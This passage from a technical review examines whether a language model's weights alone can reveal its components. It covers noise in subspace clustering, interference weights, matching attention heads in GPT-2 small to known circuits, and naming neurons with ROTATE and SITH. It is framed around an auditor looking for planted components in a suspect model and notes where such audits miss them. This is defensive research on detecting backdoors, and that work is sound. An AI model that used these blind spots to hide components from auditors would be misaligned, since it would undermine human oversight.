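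That calculation depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in every neuron is instead a random amount of one shared direction, with σ at only 0.5, the last part of the dot product is typically 0.25, as large as the signal. Independent noise of the same size would contribute 0.009. Since each neuron has 11 times as many neurons outside its group as inside, many of its nearest neighbours would come from other groups. Removing the strongest shared direction before clustering, which helped with face images, would fix this case, but in a network that direction might be one that many components really use.

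Noise also weakens the rule for setting aside neurons that belong to no group. To allow for noise, Heckel and Bölcskei raise the cutoff by a factor of 2.3, from 0.25 to 0.58 for this layer. Their limit on the groups' dimension then includes an unspecified constant, so an auditor can no longer work out whether the guarantee applies.

### How far noise turns a subspace

Grouping attention heads raises a different problem, because each item is a subspace derived from a whole matrix, and noise in the matrix tilts that subspace. The classic Davis-Kahan theorem bounds the tilt for symmetric matrices and their eigenvectors. Wedin's theorem does the same for rectangular matrices and their singular vectors, as *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) explains. Davis-Kahan can also be applied to a rectangular matrix W by first forming WᵀW, but *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis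 approximation* (2026) notes that Wedin's direct bounds are sharper.

Let W have singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and let E be the noise, with ‖E‖ its largest singular value. Suppose one keeps the r strongest directions. A version of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) implies that the largest principal angle θ between the subspaces before and after the noise satisfies:

sin θ ≤ √2 ‖E‖ / (sᵣ − sᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

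This holds only if ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap sᵣ − sᵣ₊₁. A large gap makes the subspace stable because only strong noise can mix the directions inside it with those outside.

For example, take a matrix with two nonzero singular values, 10 and 0.1, and write it as:

W = 10 u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.1 u₂v₂ᵀ

Now add noise of size 0.1 in two new perpendicular directions:

E = 0.1 u₄v₁ᵀ + 0.1 u₃v₂ᵀ

The strong direction changes from u₁ to 10u₁ + 0.1u₄ (before rescaling), a turn of about 0.6 degrees. The theorem's upper bound is 0.8 degrees. The weak direction changes from u₂ to u₂ + u₃, a turn of 45 degrees. For the full two-dimensional subspace, the gap is 0.1, no larger than the noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Noise of the same size could cancel the weak direction completely.

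The Frobenius norm of the noise is only 1.4% of that of W. But a span gives both directions equal weight, so the affinity between the old and new subspaces is 0.87 instead of 1. The cosine similarity between the flattened matrices is still 0.9999. An auditor who compared heads by their spans could therefore mistake a trivial change in a matrix for a substantial one.

A head's output matrix O in GPT-2 small has 64 columns, so there is no 65th singular value and the gap equals the smallest of the 64. If O's entries were independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would be a little over half its largest. Rounding O to 8 bits would then rotate its subspace by at most about 1 degree, and rounding to 4 bits by at most about 22 degrees. Rounding could rotate a trained head's subspace further if its singular values fall off more steeply, because the smallest ones would be closer in size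 to the rounding errors.

Wedin's bound, unlike most of the clustering theorems, does not assume random noise. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) notes that it works for every noise matrix but needs a large gap compared with the noise. It therefore covers interference whose size the auditor can bound. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives better bounds for random noise and explains that Wedin's bound becomes loose or even vacuous when the gap is too small.

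### Cutting off weak directions

The obvious remedy is to keep only a matrix's leading singular directions, though it is hard to decide how many to keep. In the example, dropping the second direction would leave a one-dimensional subspace that noise barely moves.

Random matrix theory provides one rule for separating noise from information in a weight matrix. The singular values of a large matrix of independent random entries fall within a range given by the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) uses the upper end of this range as the boundary, and reports that removing singular values below it does not reduce a network's accuracy.

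Later evidence from transformers is less reassuring. *Small Singular Values Matter* divides the singular values of each weight matrix into ten equal groups by size. It sets one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measures perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the largest values did the most damage in every type of matrix. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some groups of larger values.

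The singular values of a non-square matrix all start well above zero, so a value below the random range suggests that training has shrunk it. A very small singular value can therefore show that the layer has learned to ignore something. Setting that value to zero changes the matrix only slightly, but the change may matter if the residual stream is large in that direction. In the example above, an input 100 times larger along v₂ than along v₁ would make the weak direction contribute as much to the output as the strong one.

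In an audit, a planted component may be so weak that a cutoff high enough to remove noise would also remove the component before clustering begins. An auditor could run the clustering at several cutoffs and see which groups persist, but a small component that appears at only one cutoff would be hard to distinguish from a chance grouping.

### Clusters that fast algorithms cannot find

Noise can also leave enough information to identify clusters in principle, but not enough for any known fast algorithm to find them. Pesce, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Subspace clustering in high-dimensions*, calculate where this happens in a simple model. Each data point is one of k cluster centres plus independent Gaussian noise, and only a fraction ρ of each centre's coordinates are nonzero. Let α be the number of points divided by the number of dimensions, and let λ now stand for the signal-to-noise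 ratio. With many clusters and a small ρ, doing better than chance is possible in principle when λ is above about:

√(−kρ log ρ) / √α

But the best efficient algorithm known for this setting, called approximate message passing, needs λ to exceed:

k / √α

The range between the two thresholds is a hard phase, where Pesce and colleagues say any algorithm with a practical running time is conjectured to fail. With 12 clusters, a tenth of the coordinates nonzero, and four points per dimension (the ratio of neurons to stream dimensions in GPT-2 small), the thresholds are roughly 0.8 and 6. The signal-to-noise ratio must therefore be about seven times higher for efficient clustering than for clustering at all.

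The gap depends on how many coordinates of the centres are nonzero. Pesce and colleagues found that two other algorithms can beat chance below the second threshold when that number is smaller than about the square root of the number of points. Very sparse centres are easier because a few coordinates stand out individually.

The model differs greatly from a network's weights. Its clusters surround separate centres, whereas the subspaces in the earlier sections all pass through the origin, and "subspace" here means the few coordinates that matter. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect sparsity in its individual coordinates. Pesce and colleagues also assume equal-sized clusters, and they name the Gaussian noise as their main limitation. The numbers therefore do not apply to an audit, but the example shows that a set of vectors may contain clusters even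 when every available algorithm finds none.

### Interference weights in a tiny language model

None of these results separates useful connections from interference in a real network. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) by measuring what individual connections contribute to a model's predictions. They count a connection as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

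Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation so that multiplying the model's matrices together gives the exact strength of each direct connection. For instance, the dot product between an input token's vector and an output token's vector is the amount by which the input token directly raises the output token's score. They call such products virtual weights. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, found using the model's activations. The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the original's parameter count.

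These weights cannot vary independently. The nearly 17 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million entries in total. Changing one entry to strengthen a useful connection also changes thousands of other connections, and some of those changes will be unwanted.

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into an output token's score, it is:

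effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is how active the weight's source is, and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. For an input token, s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. The researchers used about 537 million tokens of text to estimate effectiveness. Helpfulness is much harder to estimate for many weights, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they used up to a billion tokens and measured only a sample of the weights.

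For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It has little effect in practice because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "E" second, behind "T", which is a more common continuation.

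Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the tokens that make up Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. The largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks came from positions in the text, but they mattered little because a second path through attention almost exactly cancelled them. An auditor who examined either path alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

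Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. Effectiveness separated them better, but only at the top of its range. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Effectiveness also varied smoothly over many orders of magnitude, so there was no natural cutoff.

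Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, training had reduced the error by 4.94 nats relative to uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead gave worse results at every level of pruning.

Even so, discarding interference did not leave a simple model. In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the virtual weights, but that is about eight million, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that the tokens and features they used are the wrong units, and that the same computation might look much simpler in different units.

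The weights alone were not enough to identify the interference. In the formula for effectiveness, only w can be read from the parameters, while s and p depend on the text and require running the model. The "IN" example is especially strong evidence because it involves only tokens, so errors in finding the features cannot explain it. The model is tiny, but larger models probably have the same problem. The same team had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, went unused across millions of tokens.

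Clustering has the same weakness, because two heads that overlap only because the network lacks room to separate them could have the same affinity as two that work together. For direct connections between tokens, an auditor could partly make up for the missing data by counting how often one token follows another in public text, without running the suspect model. That would expose the weight from "IN" to "utions". But there are no such counts for connections between heads or neurons deep inside a network.

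## Tests against attention heads of known function

Researchers first tried to match clusters of weights with functions in image classifiers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) treated each network as a graph of neurons, with each edge weighted by the absolute value of the weight between two neurons, and divided the graph using spectral clustering. This method groups neurons that are strongly connected to one another, rather than neurons whose weight vectors share a subspace.

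For comparison, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the values but not their arrangement. Ten small networks were trained on handwritten digits and then pruned of 90% of their weights. Each was more clusterable than any of 320 shuffled copies, but the difference was small. When each network was divided into ten clusters, an average of 71% of a cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% after shuffling. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

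In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) had to run the networks to find out whether the clusters had any function. They deleted the part of a cluster within one layer and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random groups of the same size in that layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important. But the typical cluster was not always important, and in a network trained on small colour photographs, deleting it reduced accuracy less than deleting a random group.

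Hod and colleagues also searched for an image that would excite a whole cluster. These images generally excited clusters more strongly than random groups, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to related features. However, deleting a cluster rarely hurt accuracy on some image classes much more than on others. Clusters based on weights did about as well as clusters based on activations, which is encouraging for a weight-only audit. But the method doesn't identify what any cluster does.

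*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of very small networks, reported that feature directions often split into groups, each with its own low-dimensional subspace. In *Validating Superpositions in Neural Networks* (2022), the mathematician Julian Pfeifle proposed a test closer to subspace clustering that would look for these groups by clustering on the Grassmannian. The algorithm computes the subspace spanned by each set of k weight vectors and looks for subspaces that recur. For example, if five vectors lie in one plane, all ten pairs span that plane. If another five lie in a second plane, the 25 pairs with one vector from each plane generally span 25 different planes.

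Pfeifle's code worked on synthetic examples but was unstable under some small perturbations, because it reduced each set of vectors to a standard form that could jump when a vector changed slightly. Computing each projector from an SVD would avoid most of these jumps. The number of combinations is a bigger problem, because one layer of GPT-2 small has 4.7 million pairs of neurons and 4.8 billion triples. Pfeifle left the search for such groups in existing networks to future work.

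### Heads with known jobs

The closest direct evidence for language models comes from Yamagiwa and colleagues, who tested whether the projection kernel picks out attention heads with known functions. Most of their labels for these functions come from indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads GPT-2 small uses for this task by running the model on many such sentences and interfering with individual heads.

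| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 10 | Attend to the token just before the current one |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend to an earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | 6 | Find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
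| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name movers' answer |

These 36 heads are a quarter of the model's 144. Yamagiwa and colleagues added 12 of them after measuring where each head attends in repeated sequences of random tokens. They labelled any unlabelled head that ranked in the top ten for previous-token or induction behaviour, which let in some weak cases, including a previous-token head that scored only 0.33 when the strongest scored 0.99. The test on random sequences also can't measure whether the added heads help to identify indirect objects.

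### Two scores for a pair of heads

What an earlier head writes to the stream can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore compare the earlier head's output subspace with each of the later head's three reading subspaces to find heads that communicate. They also look for heads that are alike by comparing queries with queries, keys with keys and so on.

The main competitor is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021:

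composition score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

Here the norms are Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and W₁ is the earlier head's value-output map OV. W₂ is the later head's QᵀK for keys, the transpose of QᵀK for queries, and OV for values. The score is high if the later head responds strongly to what the earlier head writes.

The SVD shows how this differs from the projection kernel. Suppose the earlier head writes along perpendicular unit vectors uⱼ with strengths sⱼ, and the later head reads along perpendicular unit vectors vᵢ with strengths tᵢ. Then:

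squared composition score = Σᵢⱼ tᵢ² sⱼ² (vᵢ · uⱼ)² / (Σᵢ tᵢ² × Σⱼ sⱼ²)

projection kernel = Σᵢⱼ (vᵢ · uⱼ)²

Both formulas add up the same squared dot products, but the composition score weights them by the strengths of the directions. Suppose each head uses two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. If the heads share only their strong direction, the composition score is 0.99, and if they share only their weak one, it is 0.01. The projection kernel is 1 in both cases.

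In GPT-2 small, each sum has 4,096 terms. For most pairs with the highest composition scores, between ten and a hundred terms make up most of the total, while the projection kernel's total is spread over more terms. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, the two measures agree fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from the selection itself, which leaves out all the pairs that score low on both.

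The projection kernel gave clearer results in a two-layer model with no MLPs. When used to compare outputs with keys, it was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. This link is expected because an induction head uses information about which token came before each position, and previous-token heads supply it. The composition score was high for only one of the two pairs and relatively high for many others.

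### Comparing heads with random subspaces

Since random subspaces also overlap, Yamagiwa and colleagues work out how the projection kernel varies by chance. They rotate the space so that one of two random m-dimensional subspaces lies along the first m axes. The kernel is then the sum of m² squared entries of a random orthogonal matrix. In n dimensions, this sum has a mean of m²/n and:

variance = 2m²(n − m)² / (n²(n − 1)(n + 2))

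For GPT-2 small's heads, the mean is about 5.33 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. A normal distribution with these values closely matched 100,000 simulated pairs.

They then measured how far the kernels in the trained model depart from this distribution. The departure was large for an earlier head's output paired with a later head's queries, keys or values, and for two subspaces of the same type. It was smallest for an earlier head's values paired with a later head's outputs, which makes sense because information can't flow from a later head back to an earlier one.

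However, the random distribution is of little use for deciding which heads are related. The average kernel over all same-type pairs in GPT-2 small is 7.65, about 21 standard deviations above the random mean, so even an average pair would look highly significant. The excess is modest, the same as if every pair shared two or three directions exactly and was otherwise random. Yamagiwa and colleagues also warn against using the distribution for significance tests, because even the value-output kernels do not match its spread.

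Heads in the same layer also usually overlap more than the average pair. An auditor looking for related heads would need to compare each pair with other pairs of trained heads at similar depths.

### Finding the labelled heads

In the detection test, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs by similarity and checked whether the heads near the top had labels. Precision is the share of heads found so far that have labels, and recall is the share of the 36 labelled heads that have been found. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the whole ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

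| Measure | Outputs to queries | Outputs to keys | Outputs to values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On average, the composition score did little better than chance, while the projection kernel did clearly better. The same was true in BLOOM-560M, where the projection kernel averaged 0.268 and the composition score 0.141, with chance at about 0.11. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the projection kernel averaged 0.251 and the composition score 0.190, with chance at about 0.12.

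Some of the strongest individual links also matched the known circuit. In comparisons of outputs with queries, the projection kernel linked an S-inhibition head to one name mover and two backup name movers, which is how S-inhibition heads are thought to act. Among its 60 strongest links (20 of each type), 18 joined two labelled heads, compared with 3 for the composition score. When Yamagiwa and colleagues simplified the weights without changing the model's output, these counts fell to 17 and 0. But the projection kernel missed other known links, including those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

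The results for outputs and values are a reason to be cautious about this test. Procrustes similarity was the best measure there, but it can't detect whether two heads use the same part of the stream because it first rotates one head's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible. A rotation can carry any 64-dimensional subspace onto any other, so two heads with perpendicular subspaces can get a perfect score. Linear CKA, which compares the dot products among each matrix's columns, can't detect whether heads share a subspace either.

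These two measures may have done well because their strongest links were concentrated in the late layers. In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, 10 of the 24 heads are labelled, compared with 26 of the 120 in the rest of the model. Listing the heads from the last layer to the first would score about 0.32, above the composition score's average. The projection kernel scores well above this for queries and keys, at about 0.45, so depth alone is unlikely to explain those results, but its score for values is below 0.32.

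### Pairing heads of the same class

An audit based on clustering would work only if heads with the same job resembled one another. To test this, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared subspaces of the same type across all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, including pairs within a layer. For each class of heads, they checked whether pairs within the class ranked above all other pairs.

The projection kernel's ROC area was 0.809, averaged over the seven classes and four types of subspace. This is the probability that a random same-class pair ranks above a random other pair, so chance is 0.5. But the precision-recall area was only 0.047.

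The projection kernel can have a high ROC area and a low precision-recall area because same-class pairs are so rare. The six induction heads, for example, form 15 pairs, leaving 10,281 others. With an ROC area of 0.809, a same-class pair would rank above 81% of these on average, but nearly 2,000 would still rank above it. An auditor working down the list would therefore see mostly unrelated pairs, which is why the precision-recall area is low. It is still more than 30 times the chance level of about 0.001, but the kernel is far from reliable.

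Ranking pairs of heads by how many layers apart they are, without using the weights, gives a slightly better ROC area than the projection kernel. This works because heads of the same class tend to be in nearby layers. With the published list of labelled heads, the average ROC area is about 0.82. The precision-recall area is only about 0.004, though, so the projection kernel is much better at putting same-class pairs near the top of the list. That result is better evidence than the ROC area that the geometry contains information about function beyond a head's depth.

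Most of that evidence comes from one class. The table gives each class's precision-recall area, averaged over the four types of subspace.

| Class | Pairs | Projection kernel | Composition score | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 45 | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Induction | 15 | 0.229 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| S-inhibition | 6 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
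| Name mover | 3 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.138 |
| Backup name mover | 28 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Average | | 0.047 | 0.013 | 0.038 |

Without the induction heads, the projection kernel's average would fall to 0.017, below that of Procrustes similarity. The average is also fragile because it gives the single pair of negative name movers as much weight as the 45 pairs of previous-token heads.

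Induction heads gave a strong result, however, with an area of 0.685 when Yamagiwa and colleagues compared only key subspaces. These heads all need to read which token came before each position, so it makes sense that their keys use similar parts of the stream. Their value subspaces gave an area of only 0.009. An auditor who combined all four types of subspace into one similarity score could easily miss the similarity between their keys.

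The projection kernel also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve in the other two models, 0.027 in BLOOM-560M and 0.032 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but its ROC area was not the highest in either. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because 10 of that model's 36 pairs of induction heads share a key matrix.

### How the weights led to L4H7

The projection kernel also highlighted L4H7 (layer 4, head 7 of GPT-2 small, both counted from zero), a head that had no label. In a diagram of the strongest links, many earlier heads wrote to the subspace that L4H7 reads its values from, and the keys of many later heads read from the subspace that L4H7 writes to.

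To measure this, Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head an inlet score and an outlet score. For the value inlet score, they found the later head whose value subspace overlapped most with each earlier head's output, and added the projection kernel for that pair to the later head's score. For the outlet score, they found the earlier head whose output best matched each later head's queries, keys or values, and added the kernel to the earlier head's score. L4H7 had the highest inlet score for values (228, compared with 181 for the runner-up) and the highest outlet score for keys (264, compared with 192).

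This pattern suggested that L4H7 might be an identity head, which attends mainly to the current token and so passes on information from the same position. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this by running the model on random token sequences. On average, L4H7 gave 36% of its attention to the current token, the sixth-highest share in the model. Attention spread evenly over all available tokens would have given about 3%.

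In this case, the weights were useful for finding a possible explanation, but testing it required activations. Hub scores would not detect identity heads in general. L0H3, the strongest identity head, gives 97% of its attention to the current token but is not in the top ten for any inlet or outlet score, and several of the highest-scoring hubs are not identity heads. But BLOOM-560M has two identity heads that also act as hubs, so the connection may not be a coincidence.

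It is also unclear what L4H7 contributes to the model, and Yamagiwa and colleagues leave the question open. The residual stream already carries information from layer to layer at the same position, so a head that copies it might seem redundant. Removing L4H7 and measuring what the model loses would help to show what the head contributes.

### From ranked pairs to clusters

Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads but did not cluster them. The members of a cluster must resemble one another as a group, whereas a ranking can score well because of a few strong links. A clustering method would also have to assign the 108 unlabelled heads to clusters or exclude them by some rule. The induction heads seem the most likely to form a recognisable cluster, at least when compared by their keys. The duplicate-token heads are unlikely to form one, because their average ROC area was 0.448, slightly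 worse than chance.

The results of such a clustering would be hard to judge because the labels mainly describe what heads do in one task, and an unlabelled head may play an important role in another. Yamagiwa and colleagues count every unlabelled head as a wrong answer in the detection test, so some apparent errors may be real but unlabelled relationships. They suggest repeating the comparison on other tasks with known circuits, such as completing Python documentation.

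Each labelled head also belongs to only one class in the study, although some have several functions. L10H7 is a negative name mover, but it is also among the ten strongest induction heads and is the head known for suppressing copying. A method that grouped it with the induction heads would score lower, even though that grouping is reasonable.

All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the comparisons leave out the MLP layers, which contain most of the weights in each layer. Some heads may pass information to later heads through an MLP that changes it, and comparing the heads' subspaces directly could miss this connection. It is unknown whether the projection kernel would work as well on a much larger model. A good next test would be to cluster the heads of such a model separately by each type of subspace and check whether the clusters match function better than a grouping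 by layer.

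## Naming components with and without data

After clustering has grouped neurons, the auditor still has to name each group by working out what its members respond to or produce, and then confirm that the group causes the behaviour its name suggests. Researchers describe several recent methods as data-free, but the term usually refers to finding the components and only sometimes to naming them. Researchers have confirmed the names by running the model.

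Some tests need a large sample of ordinary text, while others need only a few sentences written for the purpose. An auditor without the training data could still write those sentences, but would have to run the suspect model to use them.

### Reading weights as words

A language model ends by multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix U to score every token in its vocabulary. An auditor can also multiply any other stream vector by U. For a neuron's output vector, the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron directly promotes. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied this method to the singular vectors of language models' weight matrices and found that the top tokens often shared a theme.

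A list of top tokens can be misleading, though. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) gives the example of a vector that represents a red apple. If the dictionary contains "red" and "apple" but nothing that combines them, the closest match captures only half the meaning. A vector may also mix several unrelated concepts, and the strongest can fill the top of the list and hide the rest.

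### Splitting a neuron into channels

The ROTATE algorithm, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate the concepts mixed together in one neuron. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For token scores z, it is:

kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. A vector that gives one token in 1,000 a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 995, while one that gives half the tokens a score of 1 has a kurtosis of −2. High kurtosis therefore suggests that a vector acts on a small set of tokens, which may share a meaning. In Llama-2-7B, neurons that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile for their layers. Kurtosis is near zero in untrained weights and rises sharply early in training.

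Given a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v of the same length:

minimise 1 − cosine(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU)

The algorithm produces v by reflecting the neuron's weight vector w, and adjusts the reflection by gradient descent. The kurtosis term pushes v towards a few tokens. A reflection can map w to any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps v near w.

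Each solution is called a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the algorithm hides the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, repeating this 50 times for each weight vector. It also hides "glitch tokens", which training has barely updated and whose extreme vectors would otherwise attract the search. Applying ROTATE to every neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes about 6.7 hours on one high-end GPU.

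The 50 channels together reproduce the direction of the original vector with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search keeps every channel near the neuron. The average of 50 otherwise unrelated vectors, each with a cosine of only 0.4 with the neuron, would also have a cosine of 0.95 with it. Runs from different random starts found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs, which is more reassuring.

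The channels do more than reorder the neuron's own top tokens. In a sample of 20 Gemma-2-2B neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's top 200. Their median rank in the neuron's list was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens. The names need testing because the neuron as a whole barely promotes most of the words used to name its channels.

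### Testing the channel names

To test the names, the researchers had a language model describe each channel and then write 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that did not. They ran all 80 through the model under study. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. In a separate test of coverage, they took text that strongly activated the neuron and chose the channel that best matched it. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from a list of five.

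The baselines for ROTATE are sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each neuron, the baselines use the dictionary features most aligned with its weights. The table gives percentages for 100 neurons per layer and shows the better of two autoencoder baselines in each case.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
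|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that passed, ROTATE | 71 | 58 | 46 | 47 |
| Descriptions that passed, autoencoder | 49 | 46 | 34 | 37 |
| Descriptions that passed, random baseline | 25 | 20 | 17 | 24 |
| Correct choices, ROTATE | 55 | 49 | 55 | 60 |
| Correct choices, autoencoder | 44 | 41 | 42 | 49 |
| Correct choices, chance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

ROTATE clearly beat a method that learned its features from data. Even so, more than half of its descriptions in Gemma failed the test.

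Naming the channels did use data. The language model that wrote the names saw each channel's top 50 tokens and examples of text that activated the channel, drawn from a sample of two million tokens. These examples cannot explain all of ROTATE's success. When neurons were instead split by repeatedly taking and hiding the top 50 tokens, and the resulting groups were described by the same procedure, only 10% of the descriptions passed and the judge chose correctly 4% of the time. This test covered only 20 neurons, but it suggests that reading top tokens directly is a poor way to name a neuron's parts. It is still unknown how well ROTATE's names would do without the example text.

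The researchers also removed single channels from a neuron's input vector w. Removing the channel that best matched a text reduced the neuron's activation on that text almost to zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. This result follows partly from the set-up, because removing a unit-length channel v from w lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the largest v · x.

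For output vectors, they inserted the neuron's vector into the model in place of a token and had the model describe it. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's top tokens in the description by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%. This supports the view that the channels carry separate content. But the model decoded an isolated vector scaled up several hundred times, so the test does not show what the neuron contributes when the model processes ordinary text.

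One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found input channels for both "negative" and "until", and output channels that promote different words depending on the activation's sign. In Llama, one neuron's input channels included "instructions" and "loyalty", and its output channels included "follow", "orders" and "submission". An auditor might reasonably examine that neuron more closely, but could not tell from the words alone whether it makes the model more obedient.

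ROTATE can only find meanings that line up with the vocabulary. It would miss neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence. It also works on one neuron at a time, so it does not find groups of neurons that work together.

### Describing heads in an image model

Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, applies a similar idea to attention heads in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space. They mainly studied the last four layers of a version with 16 heads per layer. Each head's value-output map has 64 singular directions on the output side, which makes 4,096 across the four layers. Before taking the SVD, they folded the normalisation gains into the weights and subtracted averages, as an auditor of GPT-2 would have to do.

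SITH maps each direction into the shared space and describes it with phrases from ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million concepts. It starts with the closest phrase, subtracts what that phrase explains, and then adds further phrases one at a time. For a remainder r, each candidate phrase g gets the score:

score = r · g + λ × (average similarity between g and the phrases already chosen)

After each choice, the algorithm recalculates the weights of all the chosen phrases, keeping every weight non-negative. With λ = 0, it would only try to reproduce the direction accurately. A larger λ favours phrases that make sense together. In one head, the algorithm described the strongest direction as "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background", and the head's five strongest directions all concerned colours. Another head dealt with letters, and a third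 with materials.

No setting reproduced every direction accurately, even with 50 phrases. But when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's directions with the reconstructed ones, the model's accuracy at classifying images barely changed. In a check with a vision-language model, the images closest to each direction also generally matched that direction's description.

Editing the model gives the best evidence that the names describe causes. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, some birds appear outside their natural habitat, so backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Gentile and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of all 4,096 directions and flag those related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular values of the flagged directions to zero.

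| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, chosen using activations | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions removed, chosen by SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

These directions were chosen without looking at the bird photographs, so their names correctly predicted the effect of removing them. The edit also did slightly better than one based on TextSpan, an earlier method that names whole heads from their activations on a large image collection.

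A similar edit aimed at unsafe content was much less successful at making the model retrieve the safe member of a matched pair even when the query was unsafe. It raised the success rate only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries, while a model trained for this purpose scored 46.3% and 62.3%. The relevant information may also pass through earlier layers or MLPs, which the edit did not change, so naming one component correctly does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

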